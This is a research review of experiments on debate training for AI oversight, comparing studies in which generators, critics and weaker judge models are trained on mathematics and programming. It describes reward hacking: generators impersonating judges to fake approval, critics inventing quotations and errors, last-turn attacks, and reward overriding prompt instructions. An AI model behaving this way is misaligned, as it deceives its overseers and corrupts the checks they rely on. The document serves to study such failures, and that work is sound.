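*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares its own study with one of these studies, by Wells and colleagues. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both generator and critic on the harder problems in MATH, with a much weaker Llama model with eight billion parameters as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose during training and ended between the results for consultancy and for training on ground truth. When a copy of the Qwen model was the judge, the three methods gave similar results, because that judge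 could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

The critic began to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a four-turn version, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the Llama judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

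The generator kept improving even under such a judge. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so it can still work if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions earn five times as much reward on average. But if four of eight attempts are correct, this judge will reject all eight about 61% of the time, and the generator will learn nothing from that group. A critic that convinces the judge to reject most solutions can therefore slow learning even while the judge still favors correct ones.

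These results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. The critic's behaviour is better established than debate's advantage over consultancy, because the behaviour appeared with both judges.

### Selecting the best attempts instead of training

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same game without updating any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then gave the probability that each solution was correct after reading a critique of it. Drawing $n$ solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score imitates training a generator to win, and a larger $n$ imitates more training. In a pool of $N$ solutions, the chance of selecting the one with rank $r$ (where $N$ is the best) is

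$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the solution the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. The same method can strengthen the critic by selecting the critique that lowers the judge's score most.

The main tests used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, most of which Sonnet usually got wrong. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic fixed this and reduced the loss of accuracy on the Lean proofs. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

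One reason may be that ordinary critiques already provide most of the benefit. For example, a judge might at first score a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Given three critiques of each, it might then score the wrong solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the correct one 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correct solution now wins on the average score (0.7 to 0.6), so using the lowest score (0.6 to 0.1) widens the margin but doesn't change the choice. A follow-up analysis supports this explanation. Averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging ones added little, except on programming problems where the generator could also reply.

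Allowing a reply raised accuracy on the programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment gave the generator a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

A stronger critic may still help, even though there was no measurable benefit overall. The estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter, and the effect varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, selecting stronger critiques helped because they were better at finding an input that made the program fail.

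One of these critiques also shows how little a judge may check. The wrong program used a formula for the average length of a random walk. In one small case, a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves to a random neighbour until it has visited all three. The formula gives 6 steps. A weaker critique contained the same answer, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique put the answer at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other end. The judge was therefore persuaded by a wrong answer, although it was right to reject the program.

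### Debate training with a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the strongest evidence that debate can improve training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the trained model could at the start, but the trained model soon overtook the judge.

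The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. Both can reason privately before writing. The judge decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share $r$ of verdicts that accept the answer, and the critic's is $1-r$. With six acceptances out of eight, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model plays both roles and learns from both rewards. The correct answers are used only to measure progress.

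In the comparison run, the judge saw the solution without a critique. A third run replaced the judge with a check against the right answer, to estimate the best result training could achieve. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on held-out problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Ground truth | 77.30% |

Ground truth beat the judge alone by 4.67 points, and debate recovered 2.11 of them:

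$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

This is the 45% that Kenton and colleagues report. The gain is only about two points, and they consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic but fell without one. This matters because debate is meant for tasks without known answers, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training.

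### How the judge loses track of the truth

To follow the judge during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{AD - BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $C$ and $D$ are the same counts for wrong answers. A value of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

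Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. Later the generator has learned to sound more convincing but still gets 75 answers right, and the judge accepts 74 of them and 22 of the wrong ones. The average reward, which is the only measure that training uses, rises from 0.80 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.24.

In the run without a critic, the generator learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, as if somebody had already approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

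Tricks that exploit the judge may spread quickly because they work on any question, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. When rewards were based on ground truth, they rose well above those on held-out problems for the problems used in training. This gap was much smaller when a judge gave the rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve problems. If so, training on a few questions where the judge can be exploited could teach a model to exploit it on all of them.

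With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't appear. The generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, so the reward evidently outweighed the instruction.

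### Testing whether both players improve

The generator's win rate against the current critic is a poor measure of learning because it can stay the same while both players improve. Cross-play tests avoid this by matching players from different points in training. If a later generator beats the same critic more often than an earlier one did, the generator has improved.

Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint with opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and later. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training, when its accuracy also levelled off. The critic improved clearly only for the first quarter. The researchers saw no obvious cycles, in which each player keeps changing its strategy to beat the other's latest one without getting better overall. Comparing checkpoints this close together might miss a slow cycle, though the stable accuracy makes a harmful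 one less likely.

### How certain the advantage is

The two-point gain is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak. This calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent but, as they acknowledge, such attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so the probability is too high. If this correlation cut the effective number of attempts to a quarter, the margin of error would double and the probability would fall to about 93%.

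The 45% figure also depends on a single run with ground truth. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%.

A larger concern is that the debate runs were set up to learn more slowly. They used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower training could delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing, and a run without a critic at the same low rate would help to separate the critic's effect from that of slower training. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy in the debate runs reached a higher peak and then stayed there. The next experiment also supports a real benefit from debate, since it compares different forms of debate.

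### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then compared training in which the judge saw a solution alone, a solution with a critique, or a solution with a critique and the generator's reply. Each extra turn kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth and improved the generator's accuracy. With the reply, the generator trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by ordinary debate with the standard judge. The reply gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

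The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator replied in capital letters and accused the critic in turn. Even so, when the judge saw the generator's reply, it paid more attention to the mathematics.

In a shorter article with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic isn't necessarily a failure. A developer would keep only the generator's first answer after training, so the critic's job is to make bad solutions risky to write. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is a better generator, but the critiques may be useless to a person judging whether an answer is right. They concede that the trained critic fell short of the ideal they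 describe, because it relied on bold type, capitals and claims of catastrophic errors.

### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome bad instructions by telling the generator to give a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, making inexplicable leaps in its solutions and sometimes mentioning that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, both with and without a critic. As before, debate kept the judge more reliable.

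With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false. The critic kept inventing mistakes, and the judge often accepted them. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a critic without this instruction. Evidently, a misleading critic can leave enough difference between correct and wrong solutions for the generator to learn from.

These results show that reward can override an instruction, but the test was fairly mild. The model had no lasting goal of its own to protect, and solving the problem was probably the easiest way to convince the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They intend debate to start with models that don't yet collude and prevent collusion from developing.

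### Rewarding the critic for the truth

In ordinary debate, the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. It might be more natural to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen generator and known answers, and compared that critic with one that only had to say whether each solution was correct.

The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well, so it could recognise mistakes, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick with its first verdict. A critic can recognise that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade a weaker judge. This limits how much a better critic can improve debate, even when the critic is rewarded for arguing for the truth.

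Other methods avoid the problem by removing the judge. In *MADA-RL* (2026), several generators answer a question, and a critic then reads their answers and gives its own. The part of its training signal that depends on accuracy is

$$2\,(R - a)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $a$ is the share of the generators' answers that were right. If only a quarter of them were right, a correct critic gets 1.5. If three-quarters were right, it gets 0.5. The critic therefore gains most from being right where the generators fail. This needs known answers, so it shows how models can learn to correct each other but not how to supervise them on questions that nobody can check.

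### Why two similar experiments gave different results

In separate studies, Wells and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues trained one model to act as both generator and critic on mathematics problems. Debate made the judge less reliable in the Wells study but kept it reliable in the Kenton study.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model as the players | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
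| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability from the start | About a third too hard for the model at first |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No comparable limit |
| Visible critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |
| Judge's reliability | Fell | Stayed stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Their model had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, whereas the Qwen model could already do most of this. A critic with few real mistakes to find may have little to learn except persuasion. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied only the difficulty.

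The evidence for the word limit is better. In preliminary runs without one, the critic in the Gemini experiments wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. So without the limit, the second study had the same kind of problem as the first. A critique of 768 tokens is also several times longer than the limit that prevented the problem.

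The judge's strength probably matters too. Invented mistakes easily swayed the weakened Gemini judge even when critiques were short, and the Llama judge may have been similarly vulnerable. The order of turns may also have worsened the results of Wells and colleagues, since the critic had the last word in their four-turn version, while the generator had it in the three-turn Gemini experiments.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces that advantage without anyone having to decide which criticisms are fair. But it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake at length, and a limit of 150 words may not remain safe with a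 more persuasive model.

### Whether the critic needs training

The studies also differ on how much the critic's training matters. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from strengthening the critic. But Kenton and colleagues say that training it alongside the generator is essential, because preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than runs with no critic.

These findings may be compatible. Training can teach a generator a trick that works across thousands of questions, which selecting among 50 existing solutions can't do. A fixed critic might catch the mistakes that an untrained model makes but miss the new ones that training produces. However, the preliminary runs used critics from outside the training system, so they may have differed in other ways. A direct test would train the generator against a frozen copy of itself as critic and compare that with training both.

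*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* suggests that a critic may help keep accuracy from falling as players get stronger. In its simplified game, a judge has to identify an image from 4 of its 36 squares, chosen either by a consultant or by two debaters taking turns. The researchers could set how hard the players searched for the squares that would help them most. Against a frozen judge, consultants that searched harder claimed the correct class less often, by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. With debate, accuracy stayed roughly the same.

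But debate was only slightly better than averaging the judge's opinions over random squares, so the critic was mainly stopping the other player from finding unusual squares that fooled the judge. When the researchers trained the judge on the squares each method produced, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. On handwritten digits, for example, a judge that could see the player's claim reached 94.4% with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate. A small image classifier is very different from a language model, and random squares are unusually informative. Still, the result fits the Gemini experiments, where the clearest benefit was protection against a frozen judge's weaknesses.

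Training the judge isn't an easy alternative, because it requires correct answers. Training the debaters is also slow. In Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiment, the eight-billion-parameter model took four days to run 120 iterations. This helps explain why so few groups have trained debaters.

### What this suggests for challengers

None of these studies trained a challenger, so any lesson for challenger and solver loops is an inference. The most direct lesson is that a player with an opposing reward will probably find the easiest way to win, and that a simple restriction can block it. The theorems in Bailey and colleagues' loop became long and convoluted without the Guide, much as the critiques did without a word limit. Capping theorem length might have prevented some of this with little effort, but it would also exclude problems that need a long statement, and it wouldn't prevent useless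 short questions.

Most challengers get zero reward when the solver always fails, so they have less reason than critics to dominate completely. An even contest keeps the training signal from disappearing, but training also needs something else to keep that signal connected to the truth. For example, an ambiguous question can split the solver's answers evenly, and the Gemini critic sometimes earned partial reward by complaining about ambiguous wording.

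Cross-play tests, which pair a challenger from one iteration with a solver from another, could also help show whether these loops are making progress. If a challenger is trained toward a pass rate of one half, the rate may stay near one half whether both models are improving or neither is. Huang and colleagues ran part of such a test when they gave R-Zero's later questions to the solver from the first iteration, and its accuracy fell. The other part would give the earlier questions to later solvers and grade them against answers from outside the loop. If the later solvers did worse than the earlier ones, the solver would be losing skills that the current questions no longer test.
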